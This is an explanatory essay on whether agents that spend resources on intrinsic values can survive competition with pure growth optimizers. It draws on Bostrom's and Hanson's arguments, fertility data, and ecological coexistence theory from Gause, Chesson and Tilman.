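# Can value-rich agents coexist with pure optimizers without a central enforcer?

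## Why might agents who care about more than growth be displaced?

Whether value-rich agents can coexist with pure optimizers is a question from the study of the long-term future, and much of the relevant theory comes from ecology and economics. An agent, in this literature, is anything that pursues goals and controls resources, so a person, a firm, a state or a computer program can be one. A value-rich agent spends some of its resources on things it values for their own sake, such as leisure, art or friendship. A pure optimizer puts all its resources into its own growth or power. A value-rich agent's value spending, *s*, is the fraction of its resources that it diverts from growth.

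An agent that uses resources for its other values has less to invest in growth. Because growth compounds, a competitor that invests everything in growth should slowly pull ahead. A central enforcer, a body able to set rules for all competitors and make them comply, could hold the optimizers back, but the problem is harder without one.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues that agents who care about more than growth might be displaced. He is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will go on producing good things because it has produced minds, culture and wealth so far. He calls value-rich agents "eudaemonic agents" and their rivals fitness-maximizers. Carl Shulman (2012), in a blog post in Reflective Disequilibrium, calls them "Eudaimonians" and "Locusts", and argues that the two would be almost equally fast in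 a race to settle distant galaxies.

Bostrom concluded that if evolution tends to eliminate value-rich agents, only a "singleton" could stop it. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allotment of territory. A world republic, a dictatorship, or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. So would a moral code that agents everywhere enforce on one another, so a world could be a singleton without a central enforcer in the ordinary sense.

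### Bostrom's two scenarios

The first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, begins when people scan human brains in enough detail to run the minds as software. These uploads copy themselves freely. Engineers then learn to isolate single mental abilities as modules and to connect modules taken from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which spreads the standard. An upload no longer needs to know arithmetic if it can rent an arithmetic module by the hour, and eventually it can rent an executive module to run its personal life. Some uploads would prefer to do their own thinking. Bostrom likens them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. These uploads enjoy the work but do it less efficiently than a specialist, so over time more efficient uploads outcompete them.

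The end state could be more complex than anything that exists now and still contain nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom compares it to corporations and states, which are complex and capable but which most people do not think of as conscious apart from their members. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious. He also allows that the scenario could fail because a mathematics module might work well only with a language module fitted to it, so the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to count on this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains built of neurons, and copying modules and linking them at high bandwidth would change which designs are best.

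In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. Bostrom argues that humor, love, games, dancing and similar activities were adaptive in the human past but are not guaranteed to remain so. The fittest future worker might do only repetitive labor aimed at "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". A decade later, he returned to both ideas in his book *Superintelligence*, this time focusing on artificial minds. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 18*, he considers the possibility that such minds may have no valuable experiences at all if experience is not the most effective way for them to earn wages.

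Bostrom argued that if the future rewards these traits, unchecked competition will remove the agents that lack them. He saw no strong evidence that the future will or won't reward them, and he did not predict either outcome.

### The evolutionary disequilibrium

People in rich countries have more leisure and comfort than their ancestors had, even after two centuries of fierce economic competition. This seems to count against displacement, but Bostrom answers that the present is an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which inherited dispositions no longer fit the environment and selection has not yet caught up. His example is reproduction. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. Couples in developed countries have far fewer children than they could support. Because population has grown more slowly than the economy,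 average income has risen well above subsistence, and this surplus pays for much of modern leisure.

The surplus would vanish if population growth caught up with economic growth. Selection might eventually favor people who want children for their own sake, or cultures that oppose birth control; Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist group whose women averaged nine children. With uploads, population growth would catch up much sooner. A copy needs no childhood, so a population of uploads could double in days, faster than any economy could grow. Incomes would then fall towards the cost of staying alive, leaving nothing for value spending.

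The disequilibrium explains the surplus and the small families, but not why people dance, joke or make art. Bostrom acknowledges this, noting that humans in the Pleistocene did these things too, without a modern surplus. He explains these habits instead as ways of advertising hidden qualities to mates and allies. So the end of the disequilibrium would make value-rich agents poorer, but would not by itself show that their pastimes are a handicap.

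The economist Robin Hanson drew a similar picture in *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 essay on Overcoming Bias. It treats the present as a short exception between two long eras of life near subsistence. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms to supply it. Growth in wealth per head must therefore end, but any subgroup that prefers large families can keep multiplying until it hits the physical limit. Hanson expected people in such a world to be basically happy despite living near subsistence.

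Recent data strongly support the first half of the disequilibrium claim by showing that people with historically unusual wealth are not turning it into descendants. Geruso and Spears (2026) report in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that the average birth rate fell from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2 today, and that where a generation's lifetime fertility has fallen low, it has not recovered. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick go further in the abstract posted as Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), where they say humanity as a whole is probably now below the replacement level.

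The second half, that selection will eventually undo this, is disputed. Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa, whose work appears in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026), fitted a model of cultural transmission to American and global data and found that groups with many children and high retention gain share until the total population grows again. But retention has to be high enough. In *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues work through a case in which women of a high-fertility type have 1.2 daughters each and women of a low-fertility type have 0.33. Four fifths of the daughters of high-fertility mothers keep their mothers' type, as do three quarters of the daughters of low-fertility mothers. High-fertility women therefore average only 0.96 daughters of their own type (1.2 × 0.8), and the few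 recruits from the other type don't make up the difference, so the whole population shrinks by a little over 1% a generation. The low-fertility type doesn't die out but settles at about a quarter of the population, because some daughters of high-fertility mothers keep joining it.

That second result matters beyond demography, since a slower-growing type can persist if members of faster-growing types keep converting to it. This conversion stops when offspring are exact copies, as Bostrom supposes uploads would be, because a pure optimizer's copies would all be pure optimizers. Human birth rates are therefore a poor guide to how fast selection would work on software.

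### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of losing the competition. In the usual biological sense, the fitness-maximizers gradually acquire the value-rich agents' resources until the value-rich agents go extinct. In the other sense, value-rich agents survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, but their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

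Simple arithmetic shows how the shrinking share comes about. Suppose that both types earn a return of 5% a year on their wealth, that nobody steals, and that the value-rich agent spends 1% of its wealth each year on things it values. Its wealth still grows, at about 4%. Starting from one unit of wealth each:

| Years | Value-rich agent's wealth | Pure optimizer's wealth | Value-rich share of the total |
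|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 70 | 15.6 | 30.4 | 34% |
| 210 | 3,780 | 28,200 | 12% |
| 700 | 840 billion | 680 trillion | 0.12% |

The value-rich agent's wealth halves relative to the optimizer's about every 70 years. In general, the ratio of the two fortunes falls roughly as *e*^(−*st*), where *s* is the fraction of its wealth the agent spends each year and *t* is the time in years, so the ratio halves every 0.69/*s* years. An agent that spends 10% of its wealth each year halves in relative size about every seven years, and one that spends 0.1% takes about seven centuries. Any positive *s* makes the agent's share of total wealth fall. The rate of return barely affects this pace. If both types earned 10% instead of 5%, both would be far richer, but the gap would open nearly as fast. The return does determine whether the agent's own wealth grows or shrinks, since an agent that earned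 5% and spent 6% a year would be using up its capital and heading for literal extinction.

On these numbers, the value-rich agent is 840 billion times richer after 700 years than it was at the start, and spends 840 billion times as much on art and friendship. Bostrom calls even this outcome a disaster, because the fitness-maximizers would consume space, sunlight and matter that the value-rich agents would otherwise have put to better use. Strict property rights might protect what the value-rich agents already own, but unclaimed resources would still go to whoever arrived first.

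Someone who cares about absolute amounts need not agree, and Bostrom's own essay offers support for that position. His stated goal when discussing remedies is to maximize the total quantity of resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least keep it above zero. He grants that other agents could do good on balance by enlarging the total, even as they reduced the eudaemonic fraction. Whether a falling share harms the value-rich agents then depends on what they would have had without the optimizers. They lose nothing if the optimizers created wealth that would not otherwise have existed. But if the optimizers took a fixed stock of matter and energy that the value-rich agents would have reached a little later, the loss is real and could be enormous. Hanson's limit on growth suggests that the second description becomes more accurate over very long periods, because once the total stops growing,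 a falling share also means a falling amount.

A small share is also dangerous because far larger competitors might seize it. Bostrom doubted that value-rich agents could prevent this in the long run. If he is right, the second sense of "outcompeted" is often an early stage of the first.

Value-rich agents can also disappear by a third route, without dying or going bankrupt, if they stop acting on the values that set them apart. Bostrom notes that value-rich powers that foresee defeat may cut spending on their values in advance, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same adjustment in a race between companies or countries, where conscientious actors lower their standards to keep up with reckless ones. Coexistence therefore requires value-rich agents both to survive and to keep acting on their values.

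The argument is still in use. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes the shrinking share with a model in which AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so giving resources to humans slows an AI's growth. If even one AI with some resources cares too little about humans to support a given human share by itself, the human share falls to that level or lower in finite time. At a 2025 workshop on life after artificial general intelligence, summarized in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell of the research group GovAI replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which those protections survive under certain conditions, such as a contest between only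 two states.

### Whose labor, and whose values

This problem is different from the question of whether human workers will stay employable. In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between labor, the values that direct the labor, and the things valued. If a retired violinist lives off an automated factory, the machines do the work, her preferences decide where the profits go, and she values the concerts she pays for. She could not compete with the machines on an assembly line, but that does not matter as long as she owns the factory and it does as well as its rivals.

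Carlsmith expects human labor to become wildly uncompetitive as technology matures, but does not think human values must therefore lose too, because highly competitive machines could work on behalf of those values. Even if they do so perfectly, the violinist's factory still spends part of its earnings on concerts each year, while the factory next door reinvests everything. Better machines do not remove that difference if both factories can buy them.

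Whether slower growth leads to displacement depends on the assumptions behind the arithmetic. The two types may use different resources, value-rich agents may gain an advantage as they become rare, their art and friendships may add as much to growth as they take from it, or the optimizers may need them as partners. If none of these holds, value-rich agents might save more, delay their spending until the race for territory is over, or uphold common rules together with their rivals. The last resort would be Bostrom's singleton.

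## When does ecology say that a weaker competitor survives?

Ecologists have long studied a similar problem. In most habitats, many species need the same water, light or prey, and some are plainly better at getting it than others. Community ecology, the study of how species that live in one place affect each other, gives a precise condition under which the weaker competitor still survives. That condition depends on how much weaker it is and how strongly the two species limit each other.

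### Competitive exclusion

In the classic experiments, the Moscow biologist G. F. Gause, who wrote *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), grew three species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, in tubes of liquid that contained bacteria and yeast. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* sets out the results. Each species alone grew to a stable level, its carrying capacity. *P. caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia*, because both ate the same floating bacteria. It survived alongside *P. bursaria*, because *P. bursaria* lived mostly on yeast.

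*P. caudatum* died out through competitive exclusion, in which one competitor eliminates another by making better use of the same limiting resource. A limiting resource is one whose shortage holds a population back. The ecologist Garrett Hardin later generalized the idea, arguing that two species with the same ecological requirements cannot coexist indefinitely because the one that uses the shared resources better will displace the other.

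A species that breeds more slowly can still be the better competitor in a crowded tube if it tolerates waste better. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* in their cultures, but *P. aurelia* withstood waste products better.

Breeding speed decides the outcome when nothing else differs. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022) simulated foragers on a grid of 2,500 cells whose food grew back at a steady rate. The foragers differed only in how readily they bred. Stevenson released ten fast breeders, which reproduced on one opportunity in 10, among 100 slow breeders, which reproduced on one in 80. The slow breeders died out in all ten runs, after 654 generations on average. Against invaders that bred on one opportunity in 15, they lasted about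 1,223 generations. When Stevenson alternated summers with lean winters, the two types could coexist within narrow ranges of season length and breeding speed, because slow breeders carried more stored food into the winter and fast breeders recovered more quickly after it.

Spending on values looks more like slow breeding than tolerance of waste. A value-rich agent that lives off exactly the same resources as a pure optimizer is in the same position as Stevenson's slow breeders, unless it brings some compensating strength.

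### The invasion criterion

To analyze his cultures, Gause used equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had developed for competing populations. They give each species a growth rate in an empty environment, *b*, and subtract an amount for every competitor present:

growth rate of species 1 = *b*₁ − *a*₁₁*N*₁ − *a*₁₂*N*₂

growth rate of species 2 = *b*₂ − *a*₂₂*N*₂ − *a*₂₁*N*₁

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the population sizes of the two species, and the growth rates are per individual. The coefficient *a*₁₁ measures how much each member of species 1 slows the growth of its own species, and *a*₁₂ measures how much each member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1.

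Ecologists usually test for coexistence with the invasion criterion: they check whether each species can increase in number when it is rare and the other is established. A species that passes can recover from a bad year or an epidemic, because its numbers rise again whenever they fall very low.

Applying it takes only a few lines of algebra. Species 2 on its own settles where its growth rate is zero, at *N*₂ = *b*₂/*a*₂₂. A handful of newcomers from species 1 then grow at *b*₁ − *a*₁₂*b*₂/*a*₂₂, which is positive if *b*₁/*b*₂ is greater than *a*₁₂/*a*₂₂. Swapping the roles shows that species 2 can invade species 1 if *b*₁/*b*₂ is less than *a*₁₁/*a*₂₁. Both can therefore invade if

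*a*₁₂/*a*₂₂ < *b*₁/*b*₂ < *a*₁₁/*a*₂₁

Multiplying all three parts by √(*a*₂₂*a*₂₁/*a*₁₁*a*₁₂) puts the condition in a more useful form:

ρ < fitness ratio < 1/ρ

Here ρ = √(*a*₁₂*a*₂₁/*a*₁₁*a*₂₂) is the niche overlap, which measures how strongly the species limit each other relative to how strongly each limits itself. The fitness ratio, (*b*₁/*b*₂)√(*a*₂₂*a*₂₁/*a*₁₁*a*₁₂), compares their competitive ability apart from niche differences.

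If the overlap ρ is 0.5, the weaker species survives as long as it has more than half the fitness of the stronger one. If ρ is 0.9, it needs more than nine tenths. At complete overlap, ρ = 1, the weaker species dies out if there is any difference in fitness. Overlap can exceed 1 when each species hinders the other more than itself. If the two are then closely matched in fitness, whichever is established first keeps the other out.

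"Fitness" has an unusual meaning here. In *Chesson's coexistence theory*, Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) point out that two species in stable coexistence are equally fit in the evolutionary sense, because both have a long-run growth rate of zero. Calling one of them weaker means that it would lose if the niche difference disappeared.

### Stabilizing and equalizing mechanisms

Ecologists knew the two-species inequality by the 1970s. Peter Chesson extended it into a wider theory that also covers environments that vary over time and space. His *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) set out the theory's central distinction, between stabilizing and equalizing mechanisms, and his *Updates on mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2018) brought the theory up to date. Stabilizing mechanisms make each species limit itself more than it limits its competitor, which lowers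 ρ. The simplest example is a difference in diet. Equalizing mechanisms narrow the gap in fitness.

Equalizing mechanisms help a weaker species survive only where some stabilization exists. Suppose two species overlap completely and are equally sensitive to crowding. Crowding then lowers both growth rates by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at *b*₁ − *b*₂ however full the environment becomes, and the ratio of the weaker species' population to the stronger's falls exponentially at that rate. Halving the gap doubles the time the weaker species lasts, but it still disappears.

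In *Coexistence of perennial plants*, Ellner, Adler and Levine (2010) removed the effects of niche differences from a model of a real plant community, the sagebrush steppe of the American West. All the inferior competitors died out, but this took 300 to 400 years because the plants were so closely matched. An observer who watched for a few decades could easily have mistaken the slow decline for coexistence.

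Barabás and colleagues argue that very similar competitors don't necessarily coexist easily. A small fitness gap needs only a little stabilization to offset it, but one trait usually affects both quantities. In their example, two species differ by a small amount δ in a single trait. As δ shrinks, the fitness gap shrinks in proportion to δ, but stabilization shrinks in proportion to δ². Making the species ten times more alike cuts the gap to a tenth and the stabilization to a hundredth, so the weaker species ends up worse off.

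Value-rich agents that try to keep up by adopting their rivals' way of life could likewise lose more in protection than they gain in speed. This would not apply if an agent could cut spending on what it values without changing how it gets its resources, as a painter can paint less and keep the same source of income.

### How much value spending can a niche support?

Chesson's inequality gives a limit on value spending if both kinds of agent face limits on growth. The model below is a simple illustration of the question, not a published result. Let *g* be the rate at which optimizers grow in an empty environment, and let value-rich agents divert a fraction *s* of that growth to other things. Crowding slows each kind with strength *a*, and each kind crowds the other ρ times as much as it crowds itself:

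optimizers' growth rate = *g* − *a*(*N*ₒ + ρ*N*ᵥ)

value-rich agents' growth rate = *g*(1 − *s*) − *a*(*N*ᵥ + ρ*N*ₒ)

*N*ₒ and *N*ᵥ are the numbers of optimizers and value-rich agents, but they could also be the wealth each kind holds. An agent that could grow its wealth by 5% a year but spends 1% of it on art each year gives up a fifth of its growth, so *s* is 0.2.

Optimizers on their own settle at *N*ₒ = *g*/*a*. A few value-rich agents who arrive then grow at *g*(1 − *s*) − ρ*g*, which is positive only if

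*s* < 1 − ρ

Optimizers can invade a population of value-rich agents unless the overlap, ρ, exceeds 1. Value-rich agents can give up a fraction *s* of their potential growth, up to 1 − ρ, and still recover from rarity. This limit comes from Chesson's inequality with a fitness ratio of 1 − *s*.

If the condition holds, both populations settle where both growth rates are zero, and value-rich agents make up (1 − *s* − ρ) / [(2 − *s*)(1 − ρ)] of the total. For several levels of overlap and spending, their final share is:

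| Niche overlap (ρ) | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.05 | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 49% | 45% | 28% | none |
| 0.85 | 47% | 34% | none | none |
| 0.97 | 34% | none | none | none |

With *s* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.6, value-rich agents settle at about 28% of the total population, whereas their share would never stop falling under the compound growth that worried Bostrom. Their numbers are still about 60% lower than they would be without the optimizers. With ρ = 0.85 and the same *s*, they die out.

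Exclusion can take a long time. If *g* is 5% a year, a small value-rich population with *s* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.85 shrinks by 0.25% a year and halves about every 280 years. At complete overlap, it shrinks by 1% a year and halves about every 70 years. The same agent fell behind at that rate when growth was unlimited, but now its absolute numbers fall as well as its share.

The result also depends on when value-rich agents spend. In the model, they give up the same amount of growth however crowded conditions become. Suppose instead that they spend a fraction *s* of whatever surplus crowding leaves them. Their growth rate becomes (1 − *s*)[*g* − *a*(*N*ᵥ + ρ*N*ₒ)], which is smaller than before but turns negative at the same level of crowding as it would if they spent nothing. They can then grow from rarity whenever ρ is below 1, and they end up as half the population. But once growth stops there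 is no surplus, so they survive without the spending on art or friendship that made them value-rich.

### How well the theory predicts

The table's usefulness depends on the theory behind it, which ecologists have tested mainly on plants, algae and flies. *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity* (Levine and HilleRisLambers, 2009) describes an experiment that removed niche differences from a community of ten annual plant species on serpentine, a harsh, mineral-rich soil. The researchers used field measurements to calculate how fast each species would grow if it limited itself and its competitors equally. These growth rates differed by several orders of magnitude, easily enough for rapid exclusion. Each year, the researchers resowed some plots in the proportions these rates implied and comparison plots with the seed that the plants there had produced.

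After two generations, the plots without niche differences were a third less diverse on the Shannon index, which is highest when many species are present in similar numbers. Because the researchers sowed the calculated proportions themselves, this drop partly follows from their calculation. A separate experiment, in which they varied how common each species was, gives more independent support. It showed that niche differences made populations grow faster as they became rare. However, *Niche and neutral controls over the coexistence of serpentine annual plants* (Levine and Hille Ris Lambers, 2007), an earlier report on the same kind of community, found this stabilizing effect to be very weak for some species, including the small daisy relative *Micropus*.

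Barabás and colleagues collect several studies that measured overlap itself. Long-lived plants in five North American grasslands had an average niche overlap of 0.29 and an average fitness ratio of 1.5. At that overlap, the highest ratio that allows coexistence is more than 3. Algae in a chemostat, a vessel with a constant flow of nutrients, had overlaps from 0.65 to 1.1. Only about half the species should have been able to coexist, even though nearly all the fitness ratios were below 1.3. The uniform conditions in a chemostat may give species few ways to differ.

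In the model, an overlap of 0.29 would let value-rich agents divert up to 71% of their growth, and an overlap of 0.65 would let them divert up to 35%. At an overlap of 1 or more, they could divert nothing. Data from plants and algae can't establish which overlap applies to competing firms, states or software agents, but they do show that the plausible range includes both comfortable coexistence and certain exclusion.

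A harder test is to forecast when coexistence will break down. Terry (2025), in *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, tried this with 240 small populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila pallidifrons*, a highland species that prefers cool conditions. The temperature started at 24°C and rose by 0.4°C a generation for ten 12-day generations. Half the populations competed with *Drosophila pandora*, a lowland species that copes better with heat. Half of each group also experienced random temperature swings of 1.5°C.

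Under steady warming with a competitor present, coexistence theory predicted that the flies would be excluded at generation 8.04, but they died out at generation 6.07 on average. Without the competitor, they lasted until generation 7.55. With temperature swings, the prediction was closer, at generation 6.57 against an observed 5.77. The theory also correctly predicted that temperature swings and competition together would do less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

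Terry treats this as qualified support, since the forecasts were off by no more than two generations even though the experiment broke several of the theory's assumptions. The standard calculations assume fixed traits, unlimited time and populations too large for chance to matter, whereas these vials held a few dozen flies each. But the forecasts were imprecise. At the temperature where the average population died out, coexistence was still the most likely outcome under the fitted model. Terry also fitted and tested the model on the same experiment, although refitting without the main test data gave a similar forecast. A direct simulation of the fly populations came closer on timing, at generation 6.29, but underestimated the harm from competition.

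In both tests with a competitor, the weaker species died out sooner than the theory predicted. Small populations can die out by chance even when conditions favor their recovery, and no flies from outside could recolonize an empty vial. A small group of value-rich agents might face the same risk even with *s* well below 1 − ρ.

### When growth from rarity misleads

Barabás and colleagues describe species that can grow when rare but fail to persist, and others that persist even though they cannot grow when rare. In one of their models, a mutant spreads at the expense of a very similar resident and pushes it towards extinction, but the mutant cannot survive without the resident, so both die out.

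Competitors can also coexist even though neither could grow from rarity. This happens when a population needs a minimum size to grow, which ecologists call an Allee effect. For instance, some animals fail to find mates when they are scarce. Two such species can live together indefinitely if both start out numerous, but if a disaster pushes one below its threshold, it will not recover. Value-rich agents could face such a threshold if the things they value require a group. An orchestra needs players and an audience, and a few scattered musicians may be unable to restart one. A thriving community of such agents might then last a long time without meeting the stricter definition of coexistence, under which each type recovers when it becomes rare.

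Results for pairs of competitors do not carry over to larger groups. Barabás and colleagues give an example with three equally fit species spaced evenly along a trait. Each species limits itself more than it limits either of the others, which would guarantee coexistence if only two were present. But the middle species cannot enter a community where both of its neighbors are established.

Value-rich agents would face the same problem if there were several kinds of pure optimizer, each living off somewhat different resources. Extending the illustrative model to *m* kinds of optimizer, with the same overlap ρ between every pair of types, changes the limit on value spending to

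*s* < (1 − ρ) / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.6, the limit on *s* is 0.40 against one kind of optimizer, 0.25 against two and 0.18 against three. Value-rich agents with *s* = 0.2 would therefore survive beside two kinds but not three, although they could coexist with any one of the three alone.

### Why the exclusion principle persisted

In *Moving beyond the "Diversity Paradox"*, Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022) accept that species with identical requirements cannot coexist. But they object that ecologists treat exclusion as the normal outcome and coexistence as a puzzle, even though communities of many species are everywhere. They found that 30 of the 100 most cited recent articles on diversity and coexistence opened by presenting diversity as an unsolved problem.

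Counterevidence has done little to change this. In 1969 the biologist Francisco Ayala reported two competing species that persisted together although the mathematical conditions for stable coexistence did not hold. But defenders of the principle can answer any such case by looking for an unmeasured difference between the species. Simha and colleagues also surveyed recent experiments and found that, on average, only 41% of the tested pairs were judged able to coexist. They take this partly as a sign that the methods are poor at detecting coexistence. Researchers usually test two species at a time on a few measurable traits, often in a single place and season, so they can miss differences that matter elsewhere or later.

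Simha and colleagues argue that the competitive exclusion principle has survived partly because it resembles economic ideas. Darwin took the struggle for existence from the political economist Thomas Malthus. Hardin defended the principle by comparing species to competitors in a market, and wrote that "unrestrained competition will ultimately result in but one victor". Researchers who worked within the accepted framework then found it easier to get funded and published. Simha and colleagues propose starting instead from a "coexistence principle", under which ecologists would treat the persistence of many species as unsurprising and investigate what causes exclusion when it happens.

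This history is a reason to be careful when using ecology to predict what will happen to value-rich agents. If ecologists drew their expectation of a single winner partly from economics, that expectation is not independent evidence about economies. But the inequality still follows from the assumptions of the Lotka–Volterra equations, whatever led people to write them down. The abundance of species in nature shows that overlap between species is often low, which doesn't mean that competitors with high overlap are safe.

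### Assumptions behind the limit

The limit *s* < 1 − ρ applies only where crowding slows growth. While resources are plentiful, the value-rich share falls as it does under compound growth, however little the two kinds overlap. Once crowding slows growth, value-rich agents in the model can recover even from a very small share, because the final balance does not depend on starting numbers. They could not recover if optimizers had already taken permanent possession of the resources that value-rich agents depend on.

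The model also leaves out strategy. Unlike *Paramecium*, deliberate agents can save for a later contest, bargain over territory or attack a rival because they expect to gain. Low overlap would therefore not protect a small population from the outright seizure that Bostrom feared.

The assumption most likely to fail is that types are fixed, with each way of life tied to one set of values. Suppose value-rich agents coexist with optimizers because they live off different resources. If a new kind of optimizer appears that uses the same resources as the value-rich agents but spends nothing on art, it overlaps with them completely and displaces them at any positive *s*. A less generous strain of the value-rich agents could also displace them.

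A niche therefore protects whoever fills it most efficiently, whatever their values. In a pond, a more efficient competitor might take many generations to evolve, but an optimizer could decide to enter the niche. Lasting coexistence would require that being value-rich itself gives agents access to something that optimizers cannot use equally well.

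## Can the two kinds of agent live off different resources?

A value-rich agent can survive beside optimizers if its value spending *s* stays below 1 − ρ, where ρ is the overlap between their niches. Species reduce overlap by using different resources, living in different places or thriving at different times. All three depend on trade-offs that make each species worse than its rivals at something. An optimizer that could copy itself into every niche might escape these trade-offs.

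### The paradox of the plankton

In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked how tens of species of drifting algae can share the same open water. They compete for much the same dissolved nutrients, which run short in summer, and turbulence keeps the water mixed. The exclusion principle predicts that one species will outcompete the others.

Hutchinson's main answer was that conditions change before any species can exclude the others. He compared how long exclusion takes with how long the environment takes to change. Among fast-breeding bacteria in steady conditions, exclusion happens before the environment changes. Birds and mammals compete so slowly that each species must cope with the full range of conditions. Algae, whose generations last days or weeks, fall in between, so the season changes before one species excludes the rest.

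Software that copies itself quickly would belong with the bacteria. If the two kinds of agent use exactly the same resources, the time it takes for the ratio of value-rich agents to optimizers to halve is the optimizers' doubling time divided by *s*. If optimizers can double every month and *s* is 0.2, that takes five months. Economic conditions would have to start favoring the value-rich agents within months to interrupt the decline.

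Changing conditions also raise the risk that a species dies out by chance. Yet fossils from Linsley Pond in Connecticut show the same dominant algae living together for centuries or millennia. Hutchinson therefore considered other explanations. An efficient alga might need a vitamin that a less efficient one releases, different predators might limit different algae, or lake algae might spend part of their lives on the bottom and recolonize the open water from there.

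### Dividing resources

In *Resources*, Tilman (1980) replaced the general crowding coefficients of the Lotka–Volterra equations with the resources that species consume. Each species has a lowest level of resources at which its births balance its deaths. A growing population draws its resources down until they reach that level. If species A can hold its numbers steady on less phosphate and less silicate than species B, it draws both below what B needs, and B dies out.

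Species A and B may coexist if A can survive on less phosphate than B, and B on less silicate than A. For this to happen, A must also use more silicate than B, because A runs short of it first. Each species then limits its own growth more than its rival's. The ratio in which the environment supplies the two nutrients must also fall between the ratios in which the two species consume them.

Tilman tested the theory on two freshwater diatoms, algae with silica shells. *Asterionella* consumes about 87 units of silicate for each unit of phosphate, while *Cyclotella* consumes about 6. *Asterionella* should therefore win where silicate is plentiful relative to phosphate, *Cyclotella* should win where silicate is relatively scarce, and both should persist in between. Laboratory competitions closely matched these predictions. The same model explained over 70% of the variation in the two species'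 relative abundance along a nutrient gradient in Lake Michigan.

One species can also prevent coexistence by hoarding. If B takes far more silicate than it needs, it can starve A and displace it from places where both could otherwise have lived. An optimizer might do this deliberately by buying up whatever its rivals need most.

In Tilman's model, spending resources on values puts an agent at a disadvantage even without hoarding. An agent that uses some of its energy and materials for art needs more of both to keep its numbers steady. If it otherwise works exactly like an optimizer, it is the weaker competitor for every resource. To survive, it must need less than the optimizer does of at least one resource that matters.

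### Dividing time and space

Two species can share a single resource if they do well at different times. Suppose one annual plant thrives in wet years and another in dry years, and the wet-year plant is common. In wet years its seedlings crowd each other. The rare dry-year plant does best when few of its rival's seedlings are growing, so it gets good conditions and little competition at the same time. Ecologists call this the storage effect, and it is one solution to the plankton paradox.

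Johnson, Godoy and Hastings (2022), in *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure*, list three ingredients of the storage effect. The species must respond differently to the environment, good conditions must bring crowding, and crowding must usually do more harm in good conditions than in bad ones. With the third ingredient, the rare species' gains in good, uncrowded years outweigh its losses in bad, crowded ones. For otherwise identical species, this benefit is proportional to one minus the correlation between their responses to the environment, so it disappears if the same years suit both.

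Johnson and Hastings (2022) explain in *Towards a heuristic understanding of the storage effect* that conditions must also last long enough for the crowding they cause to build up. In a standard model of annual plants, variation in germination helps species coexist because the extra seedlings compete at once, but variation in seed yield does not, because the extra seeds compete the following year, when conditions have changed. Permanent differences between places avoid this problem, so species are more likely to coexist through differences between places than through changes over time.

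Johnson and colleagues show that the name "storage effect" is misleading, because a species can benefit from the effect without storing seeds or keeping long-lived adults until better times arrive. The effect can arise among algae with no resting stage, and in a model of reef fish, a rare species can benefit less from it if its adults live longer. A value-rich agent would likewise not gain a niche just by building up reserves. It would need periods in which it did well and optimizers did badly, and an optimizer that could move its capital freely would take the same opportunities whenever such a period began.

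Dividing up space can protect a species from a more efficient competitor. *Revisiting the Two-Layer Hypothesis* describes simulations in which savanna plants with four rooting depths competed for water. When the shallow-rooted plants used water more efficiently than the rest, they coexisted with the deep-rooted type but not with the other two. In general, plants were more likely to coexist if their root depths were very different.

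### Spreading faster than a stronger rival

A weak competitor can also persist by reaching empty ground first. Models of this competition–colonization trade-off divide a landscape into patches, and a stronger species evicts a weaker one from any patch it reaches. Adler and Mosquera (2000) credit Tilman with extending earlier work in 1994 to show that any number of species can coexist this way.

The condition for two species follows from the model's equations. Let patches fall vacant at rate *m*, and let the stronger and weaker species colonize at rates *c*₁ and *c*₂. The stronger species alone fills a fraction 1 − *m*/*c*₁ of the patches. A few newcomers of the weaker species can settle only in the remaining *m*/*c*₁, and they lose patches both to vacancy and to eviction, so they grow at

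*c*₂*m*/*c*₁ − *m* − (*c*₁ − *m*) = *c*₂*m*/*c*₁ − *c*₁

This is positive if *c*₂/*c*₁ is greater than *c*₁/*m*. If *m* is 0.1 and *c*₁ is 0.2, the stronger species fills half the landscape, and the weaker one must colonize more than twice as fast as the stronger one to survive.

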